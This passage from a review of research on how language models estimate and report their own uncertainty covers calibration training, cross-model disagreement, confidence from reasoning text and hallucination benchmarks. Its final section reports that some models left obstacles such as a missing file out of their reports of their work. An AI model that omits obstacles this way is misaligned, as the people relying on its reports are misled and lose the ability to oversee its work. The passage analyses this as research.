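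Suppose that three of a reply's four sentences have faithful ratings, so F is 0.75, and that its faithfulness reward is 0.20 above average. If the model predicted an F of 0.65, Z is 0.99 and the 0.20 grows to about 0.40. If it predicted 0.05, Z is 0.51 and the 0.20 grows to about 0.30. The model therefore gets extra reward for accurately predicting how faithful its ratings are. Other parts of the reward cover whether the answers are right and whether the ratings match the truth.

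Liu and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 factual questions and tested it on ten datasets. In the table, the Brier score compares sample agreement with correctness, and lower scores are better. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no extra training but received a prompt designed to make their expressions of uncertainty more faithful.

| Model | Faithfulness (1 is perfect) | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
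| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback beats ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen, where ordinary reinforcement learning had slightly reduced faithfulness. For Llama, the improvement was 9%.

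Llama's results also show that the two targets can conflict. Metacognitive feedback made its ratings follow its sample agreement more closely than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but the agreement predicted correctness less well (0.26 against 0.20). Both small models' ratings matched their sample agreement more closely than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did, but Gemini was right far more often, and its sample agreement better predicted which of its answers were correct.

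The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict how closely its ratings match its sample agreement. Liu and colleagues caution that this is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness. They also don't test whether another model could make the same predictions, so the improvement might not depend on privileged access.

### Errors the model makes every time

If a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, no measure of its sample agreement can reveal the mistake. Weighting each answer by its layer agreement doesn't help either, since every vote is for the same city. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, look for such errors by comparing the model's answers with those of other models:

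own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

The difference between the two is the cross-model disagreement. In a simplified example, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise, and each of four other models always gives the same answer.

| The model's ten answers | The other models' answers | Own disagreement | Total uncertainty |
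|---|---|---|---|
| All "Sydney" | Three say "Canberra", one says "Sydney" | 0 | 0.75 |
| All "Sydney" | All say "Sydney" | 0 | 0 |
| All "Canberra" | All say "Sydney" | 0 | 1 |

The method detects the error in the top row. It misses the shared error in the middle row, and in the bottom row it casts doubt on the only model that is right.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To compare the two measures fairly, they calculated each from ten answers. They used ten answers from one model to measure its own disagreement, and two from each of the five models to measure total uncertainty. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts, 0.14 on questions in a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement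 within a model, wrong answers had significantly more cross-model disagreement than right ones, so the method catches some errors that a model repeats consistently.

On difficult factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing. The benefit was also modest when the researchers withheld the most uncertain 20% of answers. On questions that combine facts, accuracy on the remaining answers was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with the model's own disagreement. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, total uncertainty did slightly worse (73.0% against 75.0%).

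Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weaker results on TruthfulQA to questions with several acceptable answers, which make models disagree even when they are all correct. Shared misconceptions could also contribute, since Ashuach and colleagues found that different models are often right and wrong on the same questions. Even when the method works, it is an outside check rather than self-assessment.

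### Confidence from written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can explore alternative answers in a single run, instead of across separate samples, and use them to rate its confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied this in DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained to reason like the larger DeepSeek R1. They gave it 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned, cutting the text off at a limit or adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. They compared its stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much ten separately generated answers differ in meaning. The ten answers together were about as long as 200 tokens of reasoning.

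| Questions | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, 200 tokens | AUROC of ratings, no reasoning | AUROC of ratings, 200 tokens | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 51% | 53% | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 27% | 56% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| All | 39% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, but made its confidence ratings much better at identifying which ones. With the longest reasoning, about 3,400 tokens, the AUROC on all the questions reached 0.851. The ratings were still too high, averaging about 80% for wrong answers even with several hundred tokens of reasoning.

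Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning, without the final answer or rating, to GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers considered in the text and estimated how likely the DeepSeek model was to choose each one. The entropy of these estimates predicted the DeepSeek model's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost as high as that of the model's own ratings. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives first.

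The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the text contains enough information to produce ratings about as good as the model's. The instructions told the DeepSeek model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so it often stated outright in the text how sure it was. The reader's and the model's scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they ranked the answers differently. If combining them predicted errors better than the reader's score alone, the model's rating would contain information that the reader had missed. Poor ratings without reasoning don't show that the information is absent, because probes can often find it in activations when the ratings don't reflect it.

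*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares when the right answer appears in a model's reasoning text with when it appears in the model's layers. At each step, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the right answer had a probability above 0.3, and they checked whether the text had already stated it. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two checks agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4% for one model on a planning task to 92% for another on a test of general knowledge.

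The researchers classified 58% of the mismatches as text that continued after the answer had largely settled. Replacing the text at such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This suggests that much of the text plays little part in producing the answer, even when it reads like deliberation. However, the logit-lens measure tracks only the right answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one, which is the more important case for confidence.

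Both studies included the same DeepSeek model, and their findings are compatible. Podolak and Verma added "Wait" to make the model continue, probably after it had already settled on many of its answers. The additional text could still improve the rating, because the model could draw on it when producing that rating. A user can therefore treat doubts in the reasoning as evidence about whether the answer is right, but not as a record of how the model reached it.

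### Frontier models in late 2026

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on many topics. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that the benchmark's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

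*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. In June, arrowtsx.dev listed rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a November version of the benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

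Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it would answer 236 of the other 400 incorrectly and decline 164, so 28% of its answers would be wrong. At a rate of 4.2%, it would answer 17 incorrectly and decline 383, so less than 3% of its answers would be wrong.

A low rate is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model can also lower its rate by declining more questions, including ones it would have got right. To separate caution from discrimination, testers would also need to make the model answer the questions it declined, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their abstention experiment.

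There is less evidence on how well frontier models rate individual answers. Kale tested two slightly older ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ratings they gave before answering had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual and mathematical questions and 0.73 on logical ones. Rating after answering helped most in mathematics, but on logical questions the ratings given before answering were better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

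Frontier models are also not perfectly consistent on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best score was 92.4%. Agreement between samples can help with these occasional mistakes, because the wrong answer differs from the model's usual one.

### Having a signal and reporting it

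A model can contain a useful signal and still give the user a poor report. In the four models that Kumaran tested without written reasoning, calibrated log-probability separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, while the models' stated percentages reached only 0.51 to 0.68. The process that produces the rating may not have access to everything the output scores reflect, so this gap isn't evidence of dishonesty. Training on confidence might narrow it.

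A model can also have the relevant information in plain text and leave it out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. An agent that tries to open a missing file normally gets an error message, so a weak internal signal probably doesn't explain the omissions. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them, which suggests that the models could report the obstacles but often didn't by default.

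The omissions may not be deliberate. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-answering test for coding agents because it more often left out key facts, so it may leave out more of everything. Testers could compare how often a model omits obstacles with how often it omits equally important good news. If it mostly omits obstacles, brevity can't be the whole explanation. Rewarding accurate confidence ratings wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a model could give an accurate rating and still not mention that it never found the file.
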